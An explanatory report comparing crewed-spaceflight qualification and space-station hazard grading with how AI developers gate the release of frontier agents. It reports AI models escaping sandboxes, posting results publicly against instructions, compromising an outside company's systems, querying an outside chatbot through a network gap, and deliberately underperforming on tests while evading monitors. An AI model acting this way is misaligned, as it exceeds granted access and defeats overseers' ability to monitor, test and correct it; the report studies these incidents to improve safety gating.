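# What crewed spaceflight qualification suggests for gating the deployment of frontier AI agents

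## What is being compared, and why?

Human spaceflight programmes put a new spacecraft through a series of tests, reviews and approvals before a crew boards it. Equipment bound for the International Space Station goes through a similar series before astronauts live beside it. Each decision in the series is a gate that the system may not pass until it meets stated safety conditions. Companies that build artificial intelligence now face similar decisions about their most capable systems, which the industry calls frontier models. These systems can work for hours or days on computers with access to the outside world, and someone has to decide when they may do so, with what permissions and among whom.

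Airliners and cars also have safety gates, but regulators can check those gates against millions of journeys. A new crew capsule may have flown only once or twice before it carries people, and no ground test fully reproduces space. The forum post *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, by a physicist turned AI safety researcher, gives the example of a sensor on the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. The sensor's builders could test it against heat and radiation on the ground, but they could not test it in the Sun's atmosphere, and it had to work the first time. AI developers face a milder version of this problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that test conditions will never perfectly match real use.

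### AI agents and their deployment

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and permissions that let it carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A chatbot produces an answer and a person decides whether to act on it, but an agent can send the email, change the database or run the program itself.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents that met four criteria. An agent had to do most of a task without continuous input from its user. It had to pursue a broad goal through several steps, which in practice meant using tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions. It also had to be able to change things on a computer as well as read them, and to handle vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks. The ability to change things matters most for safety, because a chatbot usually does harm through a person, such as someone who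 runs malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can break into a website directly.

The same model can power both a chatbot and an agent. Nearly all 30 products in the index run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The products differ largely in the tools, passwords and permissions they give the model, so assessing only the model misses much of what could go wrong.

Deployment begins inside the company, before outsiders can use a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company confines models to sandboxes (isolated computing environments). In internal deployment, its own staff use the model under close monitoring. External deployment gives access to people outside the company, often in steps, from a few chosen testers to paying customers and then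 the general public. Developers have written rules for some of these steps, but the rules differ in what they require and when.

A model can affect outsiders while it is still in internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, staff told the model to report its results only on an internal chat channel. The model got past restrictions on outside access and posted the results to a public software project, where other participants saw the method and built on it before OpenAI took the post down. After this and other incidents, the company paused staff access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole session, and then restored limited access. The harm was slight, but it occurred before any release to customers.

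### Qualification, acceptance, certification and human rating

Suppose a firm designs a new goods lift. It builds one, loads it well past its rated weight, lets it fall and checks that the emergency brakes grip. This is qualification, which tests a design beyond its conditions of use to show that it has margin. The firm then sells two hundred of the lifts. Before each goes into service, a technician runs it at normal full load to check that copy for flaws, such as a loose bolt or a bad door switch. This is acceptance testing, and it avoids loads that would damage the lift. An inspector then certifies the lift by reading the results and signing a permit for its use in a particular building, up to a stated weight. Later, the owner wants staff to ride in it. However good the brakes are, the cabin now needs a door, a light, an alarm and a way to get people out when it stops between floors. Approval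 for this new use corresponds to human rating.

NASA's technical requirements for human rating (2023) define the certification as a documented authorization from the agency's Administrator to operate a space system, within set limits, on defined missions. The system must be certified before its first flight with a crew. It must carry out its missions safely, suit the people who work with it, and allow them to recover from dangerous situations. The last requirement dates back to at least 1988, when A. Bond's review of what was then called "man-rating", which NASA still quotes, asked for safe recovery from "any credible emergency situation". NASA applies the rating to rovers, spacesuits and habitats as well as rockets and capsules.

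The certificate covers a system on a particular mission, and this is its most useful feature for a discussion of AI. NASA's certification covers a rocket that lifts a crewed capsule, but not one that lifts an uncrewed propulsion module that later docks with a crewed ship, although some of the requirements apply to the module once it approaches the ship. By the same logic, the same AI model would need one approval to suggest recipes and another to operate with access to a company's payroll.

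Acceptance testing fits AI less well, because every copy of a model is the same file and there are no manufacturing defects to find. Installations differ, though, and checking each one's tools and permissions would serve a similar purpose. Since the copies are identical, any design flaw that qualification misses is present in all of them.

The word "autonomous" can mislead readers who move between the fields. NASA calls a spacecraft autonomous when it can operate without help from Earth, even if astronauts are at the controls. In AI, the word means that the system acts with little human involvement, which is closer to what NASA calls "automated".

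Several bodies run these gates in the United States. NASA certifies the systems that carry its astronauts. A safety review panel examines the hazard analysis of equipment bound for the space station. Commercial crew companies, chiefly SpaceX and Boeing, design and operate capsules in which NASA buys seats. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses private launches and re-entries, mainly to protect people outside the vehicle. Paying passengers on private spacecraft sign a statement that they understand the risks.

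### Payload or vehicle?

An agent can resemble two different things in spaceflight. One is a payload, the equipment that a spacecraft carries to do a job, such as an experiment aboard the station. Safety reviewers assess what the experiment could do to the people and machinery around it, including whether it could burn, leak or burst, and how bad the worst credible result would be. They don't assess whether it produces useful science. The other is the vehicle itself. A capsule's crew depends on it to keep working, so even a quiet failure can kill them.

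An agent that assigns ambulances to emergency calls would face different reviews under the two readings. On the payload reading, reviewers would ask what else it can reach, such as patient records or the telephone network, and whether staff can cut it off. An agent that shuts down at the first sign of trouble would do well. On the vehicle reading, the same shutdown would be a hazard, because calls keep arriving and no one answers them if the city has let its dispatchers go. Reviewers would want a backup system, dispatchers who can take over within seconds, and a trial at the call volume of the busiest night of the year.

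NASA's human-rating terms apply to the vehicle. They define failure tolerance as the ability to suffer a certain number of failures "and still retain capability". For many experiments, losing capability is harmless, and the safest response to a fault is to switch off. An AI agent can start out like one of these experiments and become more like the vehicle without any change to its software. For example, a bookkeeping agent may start as a convenience for a human bookkeeper. If the bookkeeper leaves a year later, the business comes to depend on the agent without the developer having made a new release decision.

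The readings also require different amounts of knowledge. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes high-reliability engineering as starting from an exact account of what a device should do in every situation that matters. A sensor, for example, must report a quantity at set intervals, within a set error. Nobody could write such an account for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches capable people across most kinds of work. If a company asked an AGI to found and run a business, much of the AGI's value would come from doing things no one had thought to specify. This is a serious problem for the vehicle reading, which needs some definition of "working".

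The payload reading seems to avoid it, because reviewers need only list what must not happen. A commenter under the post makes roughly this case, drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose methods begin with unwanted outcomes and the conditions that allow them. The post already answers this objection, arguing that nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably obeys even "don't break the law", and that a capable system will find the gaps in any list of prohibitions. That argument is strongest for the future systems the post has in mind. A barrier outside the model can prevent a limited agent from causing some harms, whatever the model tends to do. For example, an agent without the payroll password cannot alter the payroll unless it finds another way in. OpenAI's long-running model did get past such a barrier, so the barriers need qualification as much as the model does.

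### Who corresponds to the crew?

NASA's standard defines the crew as the people aboard who are trained to monitor, operate and control the system. Anyone else aboard is a passenger. A "catastrophic event" is one that kills or permanently disables a crew member or passenger, or destroys a major part of the vehicle in a way that could do so. The definition excludes people on the ground because other rules protect them. For AI agents, then, who counts as crew determines whose injuries the deployment gate covers.

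The developer's staff most resemble a test crew. They encounter the system first, know that it is experimental, and can watch it and stop it. But they are often not the ones at risk. When OpenAI's model posted to a public project, people outside the company had to deal with the result.

Paying users choose to take part, but their role varies. Staufer and colleagues use a scale on which the user may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator resembles a crew member, while an observer is a passenger, and users move towards observing as agents improve. Private astronauts receive a description of the risks before signing a consent form, but users of AI agents have little to read beforehand. At the end of 2025, 135 of the index's 240 safety-related entries had no public information, and only four of the 30 agents came with agent-specific safety evaluations.

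Agents also affect people who never chose to be involved, such as the recipient of an agent's email, the owner of a website it visits, or the patient whose file it opens. Most agents in the index do not tell third parties by default that they are AI, so these people may not know there is anything to refuse. People can be exposed even if an agent has not been released to customers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledged in October 2026 that, during internal security tests, OpenAI's models escaped their confinement and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an outside company.

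On the vehicle reading, the natural counterpart of the crew is the agent's users. On the payload reading, it is everyone who shares a computer system with the agent. This second comparison is weaker, because astronauts on the station have training, know which experiments are aboard and have agreed to live with them. A stranger who gets an agent's email is more like someone who lives under a rocket's flight path, and regulators allow such people far less risk than they allow astronauts. A gate that used crew safety limits would therefore be too lenient for bystanders, even if it suited staff and informed users.

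### Who has drawn on spaceflight and its neighbours

Much of the writing that applies these fields to AI consists of essays and forum posts whose proposals rest more on analogy than on trials. O'Connor (2023), a Space Force officer and former flight test engineer, argued in an opinion article that AI developers should learn from the long and often lethal history of flight testing. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 forum essay, takes the Moon missions as its model and the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger as its warning. It proposes fixed safety criteria for each level of AI capability, an independent body with the power to halt progress, and at least sixty business days for outside evaluators. The essay offers no evidence that sixty days would catch problems that the twenty in the European Union's code of practice would miss. It also oversimplifies the history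 by saying that Apollo skipped no step, which is hard to reconcile with NASA's late decision to send Apollo 8 around the Moon.

Research papers have looked more to aviation. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) uses as a model DO-178, the standard for airborne software, which requires traceability throughout development, and cites a limit of one failure in a billion hours for functions such as flight control. According to the paper, no commercial crash on record stems from a failure of software certified under the standard. That claim does not cover crashes in which software follows a flawed specification, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, when flight-control software acted on false sensor readings. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) makes the more modest proposal of applying aviation's structural requirements to the documents that specify how an AI system should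 behave, which stay fixed once written. It accepts that the requirements do not transfer to the AI systems themselves.

Developers have begun to borrow as well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, borrows the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company wants this kind of documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can easily become as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

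## How do developers decide when to release an AI agent?

OpenAI's full safety cases are still an aspiration, and for now developers decide on releases under less demanding rules that they write themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such rules. The rules are generally based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless its developer adds new protections. The developer tests a new model against its thresholds and adds the matching protections before taking the next step. Companies differ on which steps require these protections first and how firmly they commit to adding them.

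### The rules at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. If a model reaches the lower one, High, OpenAI will not deploy it until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches the higher one, Critical, OpenAI must also have protections in place during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. It also counts if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

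At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends which protections a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, urged OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the group. It also urged OpenAI to set measurable thresholds and to assess the dangers of internal use before, rather than after, staff adopt a model widely.

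Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Before it deploys a model broadly, an internal body must approve a documented safety case, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to some large internal deployments, where a model could greatly speed up AI research. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) adds a second set of thresholds, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas of risk. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the addition but calls the new governance section thin and notes that the company still relies on its own judgement. Because DeepMind both writes and approves its safety cases, they are weaker than ones that have to satisfy an outsider.

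Anthropic has moved away from a fixed gate. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, matched levels of capability with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause both development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The main text of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, consists of recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety work, and rules for publishing Risk Reports and having outsiders review them. The old levels are left to notes in one appendix, and another covers commitments related to competitors.

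A risk report can cover evidence that a single threshold would miss, such as several modest weaknesses that are dangerous together, and it can examine internal use. It is a weaker gate, though, because a company can report a serious risk and still proceed. Anthropic describes its whole policy as voluntary. It has a procedure for staff to report breaches, but it makes its own release decisions, as do OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

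### What a model must pass at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI described the stages its models go through. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers both the model and the protections around it, the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence falls short, the company can stop the training or withhold the release.

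During research, OpenAI assumes that a model may misbehave, because nobody can yet rely on training alone to prevent harm. It therefore keeps frontier models off the internet during training and uses teams of its own strongest models to look for gaps in that isolation. Monitors track everything the models do. If a model reaches the internet anyway, the system alerts the security team and automatically halts the work.

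OpenAI tightened this stage after the Hugging Face incident in July. The model mainly responsible was a research model that the company had no plans to release, so a gate only at public release would have missed the incident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes from later tests that the protections on the company's public products would have prevented the incident, but those protections were evidently not in force in the internal test.

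The next step is to move the model out of the sandbox and into the daily work of OpenAI's staff, where it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk, and beforehand it tests whether the model tries to get around safety restrictions. It also replays records of past coding work to see how the new model would behave in the same situations. Other tests measure how easily a monitor can follow the model, since a model is easier to catch cheating if it writes out its intention while reasoning.

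Before releasing a model to the public, OpenAI runs more tests of its behaviour and publishes the results in a document called a system card. Outside organisations test the most capable models. Staff also review the alerts that monitors raised during internal use, so the internal stage serves partly as a trial for the public one. After release, OpenAI looks for dangerous use across many accounts, which can reveal a pattern that no single conversation would show.

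OpenAI investigates every breach of a protection, whether or not the breach caused harm, and discloses it when the company considers disclosure possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication. If staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

An incident on 20 September gives some idea of how well the research controls work. An agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitors caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff stopped the work only two and a half hours after that. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set a 30-minute limit for the company's most urgent alerts, after which staff should pause the work if they cannot show that the alert is false. If the September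 alert was of this kind, the pause came about two hours late.

OpenAI has since described a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the delay in September, however, came before anyone gave an order to stop. In a larger response, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it found the cause and added two independent blocks.

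OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring on this scale adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Before the summer's incidents, the company had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and did not monitor some training runs that involved tools.

### GPT-6 Astra, from first warning to release

OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to GPT-6 Astra, for cybersecurity, so the model's release in September 2026 is the best available test of the framework's strictest rule.

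| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out a Critical rating and pauses internal work on Astra that does not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | It reports a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run under new requirements |
| 1 September | It confirms the Critical rating and judges the protections sufficient for release |
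| 3 September | It releases Astra broadly, with advanced cyber work reserved for selected testers |
| 29 September | It presents "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how a few days of tests and expert assessments led the company to its first judgement, on the night before the announcement, that it should treat its Astra model as possibly Critical. OpenAI tightened security without waiting for proof, as a cautious gatekeeper should. But staff were already working with the model, and some of that work did not meet the new rules. This problem is hard to avoid because developers can't discover what a model can do until they have at least partly trained it.

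OpenAI then sought to confirm the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so the company built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. On that version, Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. Experts also tested it on a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found ways to break into both.

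These tests measured ability, but to decide on release, OpenAI also needed to know how Astra would use it. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident and added decoys that a model could attack instead of solving the task. With the usual protections off, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In separate tests, attackers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

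OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's list of limitations. It wrote that the absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should weigh the results alongside signs that the model can recognise when it is being tested.

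Other results were less reassuring. Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning. When OpenAI instructed it to do badly on tests without getting caught, it succeeded. This was under artificial conditions, and Astra broke fewer rules than Sol overall. Still, the finding matters for any gate that depends on test scores. Astra's high scores were trustworthy, because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks. But a model like Astra could deliberately score low and pass the gate with lighter protections.

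Astra went through two stages of restricted access, the first of them internal. The model had to pass tests of its behaviour, and OpenAI then limited its use for a time before making it widely available to staff as a coding agent. The card's section on internal deployment does not give the length of this period or the score the model needed, so outside readers cannot judge how hard the gate was to pass. In November, OpenAI took a step towards outside scrutiny by giving four organisations access to assess its work from within, as *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes.

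The second restriction limited which customers could use Astra's advanced cyber functions. A small group of testers received them first, and a vetting programme called Daybreak Blue was to extend them to more people who defend computer systems. Everyone else got the model with those functions blocked. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives secure code review as an example of what ordinary users could still do.

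OpenAI ran this restricted stage alongside the general release rather than before it. That makes sense as a defence against criminals, who would want the functions OpenAI had held back. It is less useful for finding out how an agent goes wrong in ordinary work, such as tidying a company's files, because the model was released to the public for that work all at once. For that, OpenAI relied on its own staff's experience, which it used to design the monitoring for customers. However, software engineers at an AI company may notice different mistakes than people in other jobs would, such as a dentist's receptionist.

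### What California and the European Union require

Companies can rewrite their policies, as Anthropic did in February. Governments have begun to attach legal duties to these policies, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that new laws increasingly use companies' frameworks to hold them to account.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and explains how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in internal use of their models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design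 their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies powers to check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules.

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. A company that signs must itself decide whether the severe risks from its most capable models are acceptable before it goes ahead. It must also explain that decision in a report prepared for the EU's AI Office before placing the model on the European market.

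Once a developer has done its assessments and paperwork, neither California nor the code requires it to wait for government permission to release a model. These duties still have some force, because a false statement to a regulator carries legal risks that a broken promise on a company's website may not.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company applies both sets of rules. It grades risk in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. An agent that deleted a clinic's appointment book would fall far below that threshold, even if one patient were seriously harmed as a result.

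### Ability and access

The companies' thresholds are mostly based on what a model can do, and leave out the tools and permissions that distinguish one agent from another. Suppose one customer uses Astra, which is rated Critical, to summarise newspaper articles, while another lets a much weaker model, below every threshold, order medicines for a hospital pharmacy. The weaker model could do more damage, because an ordinary mistake is enough to make it order the wrong dose.

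Access alone is also an incomplete measure, because a skilled model can gain access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's models did in July. A sensible gate would be based on both ability and access, and OpenAI already does something similar for models its own staff use. When a model is given access to the company's messages and source code outside the sandbox, OpenAI runs new tests even though the model's abilities have not changed.

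Once a model is on sale, customers decide much of what it can access. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes agents that each have their own computer and work continuously across the apps a user connects. The user sets goals and decides what a dot may do without asking, and a separate check runs before it acts. OpenAI documented dots in an appendix to Astra's system card, on the grounds that they build on existing abilities. This is consistent with the Preparedness Framework, since the same model powers both products. But a person who used Astra to write a letter at the start of September could, by the end of the month, leave it running overnight with access to their email.

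OpenAI did consider the difference, and the extra check and the user's own rules do offer protection. Leaving permissions to customers is also practical, because a developer with millions of users cannot inspect every installation, and the pharmacist knows better than OpenAI which orders could kill someone. However, the pharmacist has no way of knowing how often the agent misreads an order or ignores a restriction. The developer has at least some evidence about that from its tests, but its capability thresholds do not depend on whether the agent is used in a pharmacy.

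## How is an experiment's hazard graded on the space station, and could agents be graded this way?

An experiment bound for the space station is graded for safety by the worst harm it could do there. NASA's *ISS Safety Requirements Document* (SSP 51721, 2019) sets the rules for everything that flies to the station, from a battery to a new module. These rules start from the people nearby and the dangerous things the equipment contains, whereas AI developers' capability tiers measure what a model can do in general.

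The builders of a piece of equipment list its hazards, the conditions in which it could injure people or damage the station. They grade each hazard by its worst credible result and then show that they have enough controls against it. A control is a design feature, device or procedure that prevents the hazard from causing harm.

### Marginal, critical and catastrophic hazards

A marginal hazard could bruise an astronaut, cause a superficial burn or ruin another experiment. Builders deal with such hazards through their own processes and summarise the results, without needing the safety review panel's formal approval for each one.

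A critical hazard could cause a non-disabling injury that needs help from a second crew member or advice from a flight surgeon. The grade also covers some damage to the station, such as the loss of its robotic arm. No single failure or operator error may lead to such harm, so the equipment needs two independent controls.

A catastrophic hazard could kill or disable someone, or destroy the station or a ship that carries crews, even if the ship is empty. Equipment with such a hazard must withstand any two failures, any two operator errors, or one of each, so it needs three controls.

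The rules count human mistakes and mechanical breakdowns the same way. If an astronaut opens the wrong valve, that uses up one of the permitted failures, just as a broken pump would.

The same one-failure and two-failure rules appear in IAASS (2018), a standard for commercial crewed spacecraft from the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety. The standard adds that a calculated probability alone cannot show that a system is safe, because the calculation rests on assumptions. *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless and colleagues, 2024) explains why NASA wants both a count of tolerated failures and a probability target. The count stops designers from claiming that a part is too reliable to fail, and the probability target stops them from meeting the count with several unreliable parts.

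NASA counts controls separately only if they are independent, meaning that no single credible failure, event or environment can defeat more than one. Two valves in a fuel line are not independent if the same dirty fuel could jam both.

Some parts, such as the wall of a pressure tank or a window facing the vacuum, cannot easily have backups. For these, NASA allows "design for minimum risk", in which the builders prove by analysis and testing that the part is much stronger than it needs to be. The panel can accept this as equal to tolerating one or two failures, but a mechanism gets credit for two only if it is robust, has few moving parts and is insensitive to its surroundings. NASA denies this credit to PIP pins, a type of quick-release fastener, because so many have failed.

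A large model has billions of adjustable numbers, and a small change in the wording of a request can change what it does. NASA would not accept a latch with those properties, so its approach doesn't support a developer who wants similar credit for a model's training on the grounds that the model behaves too well to need outside controls.

### Which controls NASA prefers

NASA prefers to remove a hazard by changing the design. Its next choice is an automatic safety device, such as a pressure relief valve, followed by an alarm. Procedures, rules and training for the crew come last. NASA likes training least, because it is hard to verify that astronauts have understood the purpose of a control, and they need regular practice to keep reacting quickly enough.

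An agent that relies on its user to approve each risky step depends on the kind of control NASA ranks last. A user who has approved two hundred harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it. Approval can still help, but it should count as one control at most, and only if the user has the time and knowledge to refuse.

If the station's power or other services suddenly stop, equipment must also stay safe without anyone's help until someone restarts it. A builder can arrange to use a station service as one of the controls, but the equipment and the station together must then tolerate the required number of failures.

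Agents depend on outside services too. Suppose an agent is moving 3,000 customer records to a new format when its connection to the model drops after 1,700. Programmers can avoid leaving the job half done by using a transaction, which makes either all of the changes or none. By the same principle, an agent that needs a monitor should be unable to act while the monitor is offline.

### A toxic liquid in orbit

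NASA's toxicologists rate the chemicals in an experiment from 0 to 4. They assume all of a chemical escapes into the cabin, however unlikely that is. They consider how much of it there is, how it affects the body and sometimes how quickly the station's air system could remove it. The rating determines how many barriers, or equivalent controls, the experiment needs.

| Toxicity level | Possible effect of a full release | Hazard grade | Barriers or equivalent controls |
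|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Slight, brief irritation that needs no treatment | Marginal | 1 |
| 1 | Slight to moderate irritation that lasts more than 30 minutes if untreated | Critical | 2 |
| 2 | Moderate to severe irritation or eye damage, perhaps with long-term effects on performance, from a substance the crew can contain | Catastrophic | 3 |
| 3 | Serious long-term injury, internal tissue damage or effects throughout the body, from a substance the crew can contain | Catastrophic | 3 |
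| 4 | Moderate to severe irritation, long-term effects on performance or effects throughout the body, from a gas, volatile liquid or fine powder that the crew cannot contain | Catastrophic | 3, and the station's programme manager must approve its use |

Suppose a university wants to preserve plant roots in orbit by injecting them with a corrosive liquid. The liquid barely evaporates, but a drop in the eye could cause lasting damage. The toxicologists rate it at level 2, so it needs three barriers from launch until disposal.

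The university puts the liquid in a sealed syringe, the syringe in a rigid box with a rubber seal, and the box in a plastic bag. NASA accepts a plastic bag as a barrier but recommends using bags for no more than one of the barriers. Each barrier must be able to contain the liquid without the others in the worst heat, vibration and pressure it will encounter, and the university must test each one separately.

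The plan falls short when an astronaut opens the bag and the box, because the syringe is then the only control left. The astronaut could do this inside one of the station's gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets with built-in gloves. The cabinet counts as one control, and NASA can count its air pressure as another if it is lower than the cabin's, so that leaks flow inwards. With the syringe, that makes three again. But when the astronaut disconnects the syringe from the root chamber, the separating wet surfaces release droplets about half a millimetre across, which float on air currents instead of falling. Only the glovebox's two controls contain those droplets.

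The university could avoid the problem by joining the syringe to the root chamber on the ground and sealing both inside the box. The astronaut would then press the plunger through the bag and a flexible panel, without opening anything. The safety reviewers would still ask about the seals. If the syringe and the box use the same rubber, it could perish in both at about the same time, causing a common-cause failure of the two barriers.

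A level 1 liquid would need two barriers in storage but only one while an astronaut was using it. NASA accepts this extra risk for liquids that are no worse than irritating because it wants the station to be a practical laboratory.

Once NASA has approved an experiment's list of chemicals, the builders can remove a chemical or reduce its amount but cannot add one without another review. An AI agent's permissions could work the same way. A customer could disconnect an app from the agent at any time but would need a new assessment before connecting the payroll system.

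NASA also has a rule for missing information. If a builder cannot find out what certain electrical capacitors contain, for example because the manufacturer keeps it secret, NASA assumes toxicity level 2, which is catastrophic. Under a similar rule, the 26 products in the AI Agent Index without safety evaluations of the agent itself would start with the worst grade their permissions could justify, which would give their developers a reason to publish more.

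### How many controls can a computer provide?

Normally, a computer can provide only one of the controls against a given hazard. If one computer operated all three valves on a fuel tank, a single software error could open them all. NASA encourages builders to use hardware controls rather than software, and applies extra requirements when software provides more than one control. Builders may have to keep the command paths separate, for example, or show that a fault in one part of the system cannot spread. NASA's software safety analysis also checks that a program does not make the safeguards against a hazard less independent of each other.

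The station has similar rules for commands. A command is hazardous if it removes a safeguard, switches on a dangerous system or uses up a backup, and no single command must be enough to cause harm. Ground controllers can send several commands as a block, but the block must not remove more than one safeguard.

This rule would be useful for agents that write and run their own programs, because a single program can contain hundreds of actions. An agent with permission to change its own spending limit could raise the limit and spend the money in the same program. Under the station's rule, it would have to take these steps separately, with a check in between. Storing the limit where the agent cannot change it would be safer still.

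NASA distinguishes functions that must not happen by accident, such as firing a small explosive charge beside the station, from functions that must work when needed, such as opening a capsule's parachutes. Controls that block an action protect against accidents, but they also make a needed action more likely to fail. The ambulance agent described earlier must work when needed, so three ways of switching it off would not make its callers safe.

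### The mission's own failure

None of these grades measures how likely an experiment is to succeed. NASA's *Safety Policy and Requirements For Payloads Using the Space Transportation System (STS)* (1980), written for the space shuttle, left mission success to the organisation that owned the payload. The shuttle's operators wanted to interfere as little as possible with the payload's design, as long as it was safe to carry.

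NASA has a different scale for the risk that a mission will fail. The classes run from A, for missions whose failure NASA is least willing to accept, to D, for cheaper missions where it accepts more risk. The James Webb Space Telescope was Class A. Some very cheap missions, such as small satellites that share a rocket with larger ones, have to meet little more than a "do no harm" rule. They may fail, but they must not damage the rocket or the other satellites, or injure anyone.

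The two scales are easy to confuse in AI. A developer that calls an agent "experimental" warns customers that it may do its job badly, which resembles a Class D rating, but the label does not reduce the harm the agent could do with access to a bank account. A low budget does not reduce the potential harm either. A student experiment with a level 2 liquid needs three barriers, just as a flagship experiment would.

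### Grading an agent that pays suppliers

Suppose a food wholesaler lets an agent pay suppliers from the company's bank account and change the live database that customers order from. The wholesaler grades some of the hazards as follows.

| Hazard | Worst credible result | Grade | Controls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a £60 invoice twice | The supplier refunds the money a week later | Marginal | The firm's ordinary bookkeeping |
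| It deletes the week's orders | Customers miss a day of deliveries while staff restore a backup | Critical | 2 |
| It pays most of the firm's cash to the wrong company | The firm cannot pay its wages and closes | Catastrophic | 3 |
| It lists a sauce that contains nuts as nut-free | A child with an allergy dies | Catastrophic | 3 |

Only the nut hazard would be catastrophic under NASA's definition, which does not include bankruptcy. The wholesaler has to decide for itself how large a financial loss is equivalent to losing a spacecraft. A supermarket chain would hardly notice a loss that would close a café, so each installation has to be graded separately, and the model cannot come with a grade. Grading each installation is a strength of the method but also a weakness, because most small firms have never done a hazard analysis and have no panel to check one.

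The backup in the table makes a deletion less severe, since staff can restore the orders. Insurance against wrong payments would be a more doubtful safeguard. Hodson and colleagues note that NASA does not let designers count emergency systems, such as those that pull a capsule away from a failing rocket, towards failure tolerance. By the same reasoning, the wholesaler should not count an insurance payout, which comes after the money has gone, as one of its three controls.

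The wholesaler can solve the nut hazard simply by blocking the agent from changing allergy information. NASA ranks this kind of solution first. Staff then have to enter the allergy information for each new product, but the agent can still correct prices and descriptions.

Payments are harder because making them is the agent's job. The wholesaler chooses three controls. The bank sends money only to accounts on an approved list. The accounting software releases a payment only if the invoice matches an order and a delivery. A clerk phones the supplier before approving any payment over £5,000.

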